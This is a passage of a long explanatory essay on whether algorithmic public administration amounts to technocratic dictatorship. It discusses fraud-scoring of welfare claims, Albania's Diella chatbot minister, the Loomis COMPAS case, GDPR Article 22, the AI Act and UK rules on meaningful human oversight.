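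Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms, because they can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders and may be less biased than its staff. He considers four ways to keep the benefits without losing public understanding, and doubts that any of them would be enough alone:

- **Human review.** Some systems are too complicated for a reviewer to follow. Where review is possible, the public would have to trust the few specialists who can do it, so rule by experts would replace rule by algorithm.
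- **Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking.** The technology is speculative, and a modest improvement would not enable anyone to follow a model with billions of pieces of data.
- **Recording officials.** People could use cameras and other devices to document how officials treat them, but a recording of an official doesn't explain his software.
- **A personal AI assistant for everyone.** People would depend on whoever made the assistant, and might simply do what it told them.

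The last idea no longer sounds futuristic, since Ana can now ask a chatbot to explain her refusal letter. The chatbot may explain the appeal procedure well, but it can only guess how the office calculated her score if the office has not disclosed this.

Danaher mostly discusses what people can know about an algorithm. Janssen and Kuk (2016), in *The challenges and limits of big data algorithms in technocratic governance*, point out that algorithms seldom work alone and that their effects depend on how people collect, process and use data every day. If Ana's office published its entire model on Monday, and on Tuesday a manager told clerks to record a week on a friend's sofa as a change of address, many scores would rise even though the model had not changed. Janssen and Kuk warn that more openness does not necessarily improve understanding, and that it is difficult to hold anyone responsible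 for a system that keeps changing with its data, staff and policy priorities. "Rule by designers" is therefore a little too simple, because a manager who redefines a move can affect people's scores as surely as a designer can.

### A defence of AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, deliberately considers an extreme case in which AI makes policy and nobody fully understands how. He asks readers to imagine a society that finds a "magical decision box". People give the box goals and limits, and it produces policies. Careful tests show that these policies are much better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out why. His argument for using such a box has three premises:

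1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to establish what those are.
2. It should adopt the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic policy.

Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument. He did not think the AI of 2020 could run such a government, and he says readers can ignore the paper if AI never becomes good enough to. He then answers five objections.

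| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need full participation in politics to be satisfied. | Few people take much part now. A politics about basic values might be easier to join than one about policy details. |
| People won't accept a government in which they have no part. | They would still choose the goals, and could help to design the software. Some theories also base legitimacy on security or good results, not participation. |
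| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives. | This would rule out even automatic braking in cars. People can take moral responsibility for what a machine does, and a machine can't be corrupted by power. |
| Nobody can fully understand or control the AI. | Politicians don't fully understand their human experts either, and can judge both by results. |
| It is unclear who is accountable. | The law could hold the makers responsible, or a human council could supervise the AI. |

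He supports the second reply by citing WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The service became more efficient, and people considered the results fairer.

The defence is "shallow" partly because it leaves out bias, discrimination and liberty. It also requires that people control the society's goals through a democratic process, and that there are ways to monitor the AI, correct it and manage without it. Sætra warns that putting AI in power also gives power to the companies that make it, most of which want to maximize profit. A government that met his conditions would be a technocracy, but calling it a dictatorship would be odd, since the public could change its goals.

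The difficulty is in separating goals from policies, as Habermas saw. Suppose voters tell the box to miss as few frauds as possible and to flag as few honest people as possible. In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 claims, a threshold of 80% missed 690 frauds and flagged 30 honest people. A threshold of 20% missed 450 frauds and flagged 590 honest people. Let w be the harm of flagging one honest person, measured in missed frauds. The higher threshold is better if

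690 + 30w < 450 + 590w

which is true when w is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. The voters have stated both their goals, but the box can't tell which threshold they would prefer until someone supplies w. If the voters supply it, they are making policy after all. If the company that built the box supplies it, the voters have not really set the goal. A better box would not help, because, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, note, no established science says what a society should optimize for. Sætra agrees that technical questions are also political. His council could choose w for fraud checks, but a whole government would need thousands of such numbers, and most of them would probably never reach the council.

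### Whether opacity is the real problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, takes Danaher as his main example and argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads officials to violate the public's rights or their own duties to it. For instance, a minister who won't say how she chose a supplier may be hiding a bribe, and she owes people an honest explanation. An algorithm does not seem to have duties in the same sense, so Volkov thinks the standards for human rulers apply to it with less force. He concludes that critics of algocracy need a different argument, not that algocracy is legitimate.

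This is a good reply to someone who objects to the magical box only because it is mysterious. It is less helpful in Ana's case, where a department bought the model, chose the threshold and stopped her money. The department owes her reasons, and if the model is too complicated for it to explain, it has arguably failed in that duty by choosing that model. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues more generally that the public must be able to know about governing power and, if necessary, challenge it.

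Governments can often avoid the opacity. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies to Danaher that many public systems use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, and that there are promising ways to explain individual results from complicated ones. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes opacity caused by complexity from opacity caused by companies withholding information. Officials can also withhold information from the public about a very simple system, as they did with Robodebt.

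Abiri also argues that good results don't give a system authority. He focuses on whether people believe the system has a right to govern them, which he thinks depends on whether they recognize who wrote the rules, can follow the reasons and can get a real review. That belief matters because people cooperate more with an authority they accept, but it can't settle whether a government is a dictatorship, since some dictators are popular. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that research on automated decisions often confuses legitimacy with other standards for judging power. A test for dictatorship should therefore depend on what people can do about a system, not on its accuracy or popularity.

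### Using AI to inspect the experts

Caputo calls the conflict between expert agencies and democratic control the "capability-accountability trap", and hopes that AI can ease it. The American judge John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Procedures meant to keep agencies accountable have made the problem worse. A recent change to the American limit on fine-particle pollution altered one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. A judge or a campaigner could ask a suitable language model which assumptions the new number depends on and find the relevant pages in minutes.

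Caputo proposes three legal changes to make this work. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses to take action, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The law would specify when an update changes the system so much that it amounts to a new rule and needs a new public process. Courts would defer to an agency when it has audited its AI to a set standard, and no longer merely because it has expertise.

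Suppose an update from the supplier of Ana's model raises the share of claimants above the 25% threshold from 10% to 15%. Today the office might install it over a weekend. Under Caputo's second proposal, the office might first have to publish the change and consider objections. This would also cover cases where the threshold stays the same but its effects change.

In effect, Caputo wants to give courts and legislators the AI assistants that Danaher considered for individuals. Danaher's doubt still applies, because a judge who can't check an agency's statistics may be no better at checking an assistant's summary of them. But if the claimant and the agency each use their own assistant, the judge can focus on the points where the assistants disagree, which a person consulting a chatbot alone can't do. Neither assistant, however, can find an assumption that the agency never wrote down.

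### Four questions about control

These arguments suggest four questions to ask before calling a system a dictatorship:

1. **Can the public change the system's aims?** Habermas explains why this has to include choices that look technical, such as the weight of a false accusation. It is also one of Sætra's own conditions.
2. **Can the public remove the people who run it?** This is Dahl's difference between delegating a decision and giving up control.
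3. **Can people contest its decisions?** Someone independent must be able to hear the case and change the result. Estlund's argument requires reasons that people could accept, and a right to contest lets them say that they don't.
4. **Can people learn how it works?** Weber's parliament needed the files, and Danaher's citizens need the factors behind a decision.

The last question matters partly because of the other three. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* observes that people who can't understand an algorithm can't meaningfully contest its decisions. They also can't tell which minister to blame or which aim to change. Courts sometimes require transparency. *The contractual vacuum* describes a ruling in which the District Court of The Hague found that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because it was not transparent enough.

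A "no" to one question shows where a system needs repair. "Dictatorship" is a reasonable word only if the public can't change the aims, remove the people in charge or contest the decisions, and has no lawful way to gain those powers. The answers also have to be true in practice. If Ana has a right to appeal but the hearing is in three years, the answer to the third question is closer to no.

Private suppliers make the second question harder. Voters can't dismiss a company's engineers, though a minister can end the contract if the office can work without the software. *The contractual vacuum* warns that a public body may remain formally responsible for a decision while the supplier holds the facts a court would need. This problem is not unique to AI. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* accepts that privatization arguably separates decisions from the public in much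 the same way.

### Unjust democracies and kind dictators

A system can pass this test and still treat Ana unjustly. Suppose Elena's opponent campaigns openly for the 25% threshold and wins. The department publishes its model, parliament debates it every year, and anyone can appeal. Ana still loses her rent money while she waits for the tribunal. There are too few people in her position to win an election. Democratic control gives her a say in choosing the rule but does not guarantee that anyone will notice when the rule gives the wrong result in her case.

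Robodebt is a real case of this kind. Australia did badly on the fourth question for years because officials concealed the scheme's legal problems. But people could still challenge the scheme in court, and in 2022 voters elected a different government, which set up the Royal Commission. Australians had ways to stop the scheme, though these took far too long to work.

A dictatorship can also give people individual justice. Suppose a colonel seizes power and hires excellent welfare administrators. Their software reads the letter from Ana's shelter, an official phones her to check, and she has the money within an hour. But no election can remove the colonel, no court can overrule him, and no newspaper may report how the system works. If he decides next week that women who leave their husbands should get nothing, Ana will have no way to challenge the decision.

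The critics therefore need separate evidence for their claims about unusual cases and their claim about power. Proof that software wronged Ana does not show that its designers rule her, and an office can't answer the charge about power by showing that its decisions are accurate.

The four-question test measures how much control the public has now, but not how easily it could lose that control. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies depend on officials who object, delay and sometimes refuse. He would reserve the word "algocracy" for software that supports such human institutions, and use "algoarchy" for a state in which nobody is left to resist an order. For example, an elected minister might secretly decide to stop benefits in a district that voted against her. If 500 officials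 have to carry out the order, some of them will probably refuse or call a journalist. If software pays the benefits, she may need only one obedient programmer, and her government could have passed the test the day before.

A measure that reduces one danger can make the other worse. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. Caputo says this makes it clearer who is responsible for what the agencies do, which should help voters with the second question. But officials whom the President can dismiss are less likely to refuse an order. In Livermore's account, the danger comes from the elected leader, whereas the charge of "technocratic dictatorship" is aimed at the technicians.

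### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to offer a much more literal example of rule by software. In September 2025 its government gave an AI chatbot called Diella the title of minister and the task of fighting corruption in public procurement (the state's purchases of goods and services). According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the National Agency for Information Society, a state body, had built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government announced that an AI avatar would select the suppliers for all its contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year, according to the Regulatory Review article.

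Diella, Albania's AI "minister", is at most a future recommendation system. In November 2026 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new procurement model and said the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, says that technology will support every stage while people continue to make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella's part in the presentation was a video message.

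Rama still has ambitious plans for Diella. It would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. In an undated announcement titled *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of "autumn of next year" for using AI in procurement. The government has missed that target if she meant 2026 and has less than a year left if she meant 2027.

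Rama also gave figures to show that procurement has improved. Contracts negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and only 23% of Albanian tenders attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These may be real achievements, but Diella can't have caused a fall that began more than a decade before its appointment, and the new system does not exist yet.

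ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the chatbot a smokescreen for embezzlement. Investigators have not proved this, and the allegations concern people at the agency, not anything the software did.

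An AI buyer could be impartial and still serve a corrupt official. Suppose Arben's company bids to repair a road, but someone at the ministry has written the specification to require that the contractor own a particular paving machine, which only one competitor has. Software that compares each bid with the specification will correctly reject Arben's, and the competitor will win a tender that looks clean. Software that also checks specifications might detect the trick, if the people who control it want it to. Livermore thinks procurement may be a defensible use of algorithms in a country with a corruption problem, but he notes that contracts can help bring newer communities into political life, and software built to eliminate favouritism might eliminate that as well.

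In Albania, the answers to the first two questions depend on ordinary politics. Rama's government chooses what Diella is for, and voters can replace that government. They don't need to be able to vote out the chatbot itself, because ministers and agency managers control it. Whether people will be able to contest its work depends on details such as whether Arben can see how the software scored both bids and take the specification to an independent reviewer. He would also need to know what instructions the agency gave the software and whether anyone changed them before his tender.

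Nothing here supports calling Diella a dictator, since it does not yet decide who wins a contract. However, Caputo argues that the public must be able to identify the official or institution responsible for an action, and Diella's title of "minister" makes that harder because it can't resign, answer for a mistake or go to prison. Rama has since announced a second virtual assistant for the procurement system, named Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

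## Laws that reserve the decision for a person

Albania's government says people will still make its procurement decisions, whatever Diella contributes. Courts and legislatures elsewhere have tried to put that kind of promise into law. Some of their rules limit how much weight a judge or official may give to a score, and others restrict decisions made without a person. How well these rules would protect someone like Ana depends largely on how much an official must do before the decision counts as his own.

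### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data on other offenders. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation. The sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

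Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on data about other people denied him an individualized sentence, and that the software should not have considered his sex.

Loomis lost, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) restricts how the state's judges may use risk scores. A judge may consider a score when assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it must not be the deciding factor. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

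Any background report with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The warnings also state that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

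The court knew that the scores could miss case-specific factors. It cited the state's Department of Corrections, which said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not pick up, and encouraged them to override it in those cases. The court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

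The line between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to follow in practice. A judge who concludes from a score that a man can't live safely in the community will probably send him to prison, so the score has helped determine whether he is locked up. Loomis's judge named the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence largely because the judge said afterwards that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

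The word "determinative" raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the crime and the offender's record settle the sentence in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, the other factors are evenly balanced and a high score tips the judge towards prison. The score makes a difference only in that case, and there it decides the outcome. If the rule forbids this, judges have no reason to look at the score. If the rule allows it whenever the judge can also list other reasons, it forbids very little, because a judge sending someone to prison can nearly always list some. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She did not explain how an appeal court could tell which a judge had done.

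Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She also thought her own court did not understand the tool. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly reads the decision as a compromise in which statistics inform the judge's moral judgement but do not replace it. He doubts that the compromise will last, because of automation bias. The case itself also gives a reason to doubt that the warnings work. Loomis's background report already included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them.

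### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Europe's best-known rule concerns whether a person took part in the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The European Union adopted a broader version in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

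An office cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "accept" on every score. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token review.

In a German credit dispute, the credit information company SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If that was right, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

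The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organization that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The Court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person affected never objects.

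The judgment could help Ana if she lived in the EU and the officials in her office nearly always followed the score. But it concerned a score that one organization gave to another, and the Court was worried partly because the lender couldn't explain it. A department that runs its own model can't claim in the same way that it doesn't know how the score was produced, so a court might analyse its decisions differently.

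A court would also have to determine how strongly the officials drew on the score. A high acceptance rate would not prove that they relied on it heavily, because careful officials also accept the scores they agree with. The court would also need evidence such as how long officials had each file open and whether they contacted anyone.

A fully automated decision can be lawful if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorizes it. The last exception matters most for public offices, because it lets a parliament authorize software to make decisions, including in the fight against fraud. The text of Article 22 sets out minimum safeguards only for contracts and consent. People must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The CJEU said that a law authorizing automated decisions must provide these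 safeguards too. So a parliament could let software stop Ana's payment, as long as she can then get a person to review the decision.

The GDPR does not cover police investigations and criminal prosecutions. A separate EU directive, with a similar rule on automated decisions, applies to those.

EU law gives people more help with secret formulas than Loomis had. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organizations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they think an explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must take that claim to the competent authority or court and can't simply refuse to answer. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record in the COMPAS report, including the count of 12 arrests, but neither he nor the judges could see how much each answer counted.

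### The AI Act's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

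The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. A model that withholds emergency payments would probably qualify. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted earlier that year, postponed them. The new date for uses such as public benefits is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service last updated in October 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026.

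Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so postponing those demands does not satisfy her. Someone who shares the critics' worries about public offices will dislike the delay for the opposite reason, because the oversight rule will not apply to those offices for another sixteen months.

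When the rule does apply, Ana's official could comply with it and still withhold her money. His screen has an override button, he has taken a course on automation bias, and his manager has told him he is free to disagree. He also has forty files to clear by five o'clock. Article 14 requires that he be able to overrule the system, but it doesn't require him to phone Ana before he clicks "accept".

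Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The prohibition does not cover tools that support a person's own assessment, if that assessment is based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. As with Article 22, involving a person in the assessment can make an otherwise forbidden use lawful.

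### Instructions to agencies and judges

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Instead, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued instructions to federal agencies in April 2025. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

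On paper, this would give Ana more protection than Article 14 does, since she could ask for a review herself. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing, and many agencies have not supplied the required risk information. The narrow "principal basis" test also lets an agency avoid these duties by saying that its official merely took the score into account. Because these are instructions, not a statute, a president can weaken them without a vote in Congress.

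Courts have also written their own rules. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy for the state's district courts that is stricter than *Loomis*. Judges may not use AI tools to reach findings, grant remedies or decide on an order or judgment. They may use approved tools for other work, such as translation, but a qualified person has to check the results, and courts must keep a record of each use. Judges don't have to work out how much weight to give a score, because they may give it none. But they also can't use AI to find something they overlooked in a long file if doing so would help decide the case. The policy is also hard to enforce against a judge who consults a chatbot at home.

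Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, wants people to declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. These declarations could help a judge who suspects that a witness's words are not her own, but they would not show the witness whether the judge had used AI to decide the case.

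### Britain's rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with four articles on 5 February 2026. The EU prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, while Britain now generally allows them if the organization provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

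Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists the main safeguards: the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision was based solely on automated processing. They do not apply if there was meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

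The table sets out how the European and British rules would probably apply to different versions of what happened in Ana's office.

| How the office decides | EU Article 22 | British safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Software withholds the payment and nobody looks | Applies | Apply |
| An official clicks "accept" without opening the file | Probably applies, because this is a token review | Probably apply |
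| An official reads the form and the score, then accepts | May apply if officials nearly always follow the score | Uncertain |
| An official phones Ana, listens and then decides | Probably does not apply | Do not apply |

Suppose an official spends three minutes on Ana's file, reading the form and then accepting the score. If a court later decides that this review was meaningful, she has none of the four rights, even though the official had no more information about her partner than the software had. She would have had all four if nobody had looked at her file. The ordinary benefit appeal would be available to her in either case.

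The rule has a sensible basis, since the safeguards are meant to get a person to consider the case and seem unnecessary if a person has already done so. This reasoning holds for an official who phones Ana, but not for one who considers only the facts the software already had. A court that wanted to protect claimants could therefore ask what the official could have found out, as well as how long he spent on the case.

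The Home Office's asylum tool, for example, falls outside the safeguards for automated decisions because a caseworker decides each claim. A faulty AI summary can still influence a refusal, so the tool's opponents must rely on other legal grounds. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines public law, human rights, data protection and the duty to promote equality. It faults the Home Office for not adequately assessing how the tools affect the quality of decisions.

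The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, thinks this is part of a wider problem. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many laws and regulators may deal with some harm from AI, but no single body coordinates them, and the gaps will leave some people without redress. The committee adds that people often do not know that AI has affected them. If Ana doesn't know about the score, she can't dispute how much it influenced her official.

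### The duty to inquire

Samiul Huq argues that older British law could cover some of the decisions the new safeguards leave out. He relies on a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones, which take pupils of all abilities. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

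The judges ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could make a reasonable selection without them.

Huq applies this duty to officials who rely on AI. He argues that if a recommendation materially influences a decision, the public authority should make reasonable inquiries into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. Ana's department might have to ask whether anyone had tested the model on its own claimants and whether the supplier had changed it since. It would not matter whether her official's involvement was "meaningful", because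 the department remains responsible for the decision.

The duty is weak because courts enforce it gently. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court said that deciding what inquiries to make is mainly up to the authority. A judge will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because another inquiry would have been sensible.

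The administrative lawyer Paul Craig wants the duty to be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. According to Huq, Craig questions whether the usual standard is sufficient and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient because what an authority needs to know depends on the circumstances. The more it relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to check that the system works.

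This disagreement could matter if a British authority had used COMPAS as Wisconsin did. Nobody had validated the tool on the local population, but a New York study had found its accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 study had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending, and a 2010 study was more favourable about general reoffending but not about violence. Under the usual standard, a judge might well say that a reasonable authority could rely on the favourable studies. Under Craig's approach, a judge could say that the authority should have tested the tool locally because someone's liberty was at stake. Huq could reach the same result only by persuading the judge that local testing was so important that it was irrational to go ahead without it.

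Neither version guarantees that Ana gets her money. Her score was perfectly calibrated, so officials could inquire into the model's accuracy, find it reliable, and still learn nothing about her partner. The original Tameside duty would help her more because it concerns the facts of the case. Her lawyer could argue that a new bank account and two recent moves have innocent explanations often enough that no reasonable official would withhold rent money without asking her about them. But she would have to bring a case in the High Court to make that argument, and few people who can't pay their rent can do that.

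Judges may also need new methods. In a lecture, Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, considered how judicial review is "not yet adequately suited" to scrutinizing AI in government. A court can examine a minister's reasoning by reading the memos he saw, but it cannot read a model's weights in the same way.

### The case for a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for a legal right to a human decision. The first is that a human might be more accurate across the population. The second is that the person affected might have an interest in taking part and giving reasons. The third is that a machine's decision might be insufficiently reasoned or individualized, and the fourth is that the use of machines might harm other people. Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right to a human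 decision.

He would still limit machines, on technical grounds, to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data to make useful predictions. That excludes many civil and criminal trials but includes welfare, bail and some sentencing questions. Within those areas, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He intends this right to address due process, privacy and discrimination, so he uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do.

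One of his examples shows how a preference for human judgement can do harm. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that predicted very well which homes had defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer bad pipes and so did less to help families drinking contaminated water.

*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* similarly argues that using AI in court is justified if it is better than human judges, even if it is imperfect, and that we may even have a duty to adopt it in that case. It cites a simulation from the New York bail study in which the algorithm kept the crime rate the same while jailing 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics. The simulation relies on estimates of how jailed people would have behaved if released,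 so the real gain could be smaller. But if the results are even roughly accurate, a right to a human bail decision would keep many people in jail without making the public safer. The paper describes the loss of judicial independence as the greatest long-term danger, and better predictions would not prevent it.

Aziz Huq's argument is strong when accuracy is the only reason for wanting a person to decide, as it was when Flint chose which pipes to dig up. Ana also has reason to want a person who will listen to her account and explain the decision to her.

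Ana wants a person to notice what the software missed. Huq describes a woman in this position, Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. A better system might have avoided that mistake, since the flag was wrong. Ana's score was right for her group, so ordinary calibration can't help her. To help her, the department would have to record why people move, and until it does, somebody has to ask them.

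She also wants to tell her side of the story. This does not strictly require a person, because a language model could read her explanation in an online form and take her partner into account. Someone who wants to be heard could be better served by such a system than by an official who never opens the file.

Reasons are harder to get from a machine, but a human decision does not guarantee them either. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses the law professor Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions with a tolerable amount of time and resources. Generative AI could suit such officials well because it can supply both a recommendation and the reasons for it. The article also considers whether thinking is a duty that an official can't delegate. If it is, an official who signs reasons he has not thought about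 fails in that duty even when the reasons are good. This is close to Tasioulas's view that someone should answer for a particular decision, and calibration does not weaken this part of the case for a human. Reasonable people disagree about how much it matters compared with having fewer wrong decisions.

Huq would narrow the disagreement by asking when a person takes part in a machine decision, not whether one does. People design machines, choose their data and act on their results, so nearly every machine decision involves a person. Most of these laws allow the person to come in late. Britain's safeguards and the European exceptions let software act first and give people a right to human intervention afterwards.

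A right to human review helps only the people who ask for it. Suppose software withholds payment from all 1,000 claimants with Ana's profile, of whom 700 are honest. If half of the honest claimants ask for a review, and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those as honest, 315 get their money and 385 do not. If the law instead required an official to phone all 1,000 before withholding anything, and the official was equally good at recognizing honest people, 630 honest claimants would be paid and 70 would not. At 15 minutes each, phoning everyone would take 250 hours, while reviewing the honest claimants who asked would take about 88.

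A department might reasonably refuse to spend that time on a small deduction it can reverse next month. It has a much weaker excuse when it withholds someone's rent, because if the review comes after the eviction, repaying the money won't get the flat back.

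## Procedures that make human judgement count

A law can put officials in charge of a decision without making them good at noticing what the software missed. How their office organizes the work may matter more, including what they see first, how long they have to decide and whom they can phone.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

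Green thinks all three approaches fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because a person already signs the result. Letting officials overrule the system does little good if they accept wrong advice and reject right advice, as most of the research he reviews suggests they do. None of the seven policies that call for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely, but together they suggest that an official must be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Many officials are already free to disagree. Understanding the system helps less than one might expect, because in some experiments explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Weighing all the information is also difficult, because a risk score makes people give more weight to risk without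 noticing.

An office often adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check it, which is likely to cause problems.

Green also objects that a safeguard that doesn't work can protect the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined two officers. Because the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

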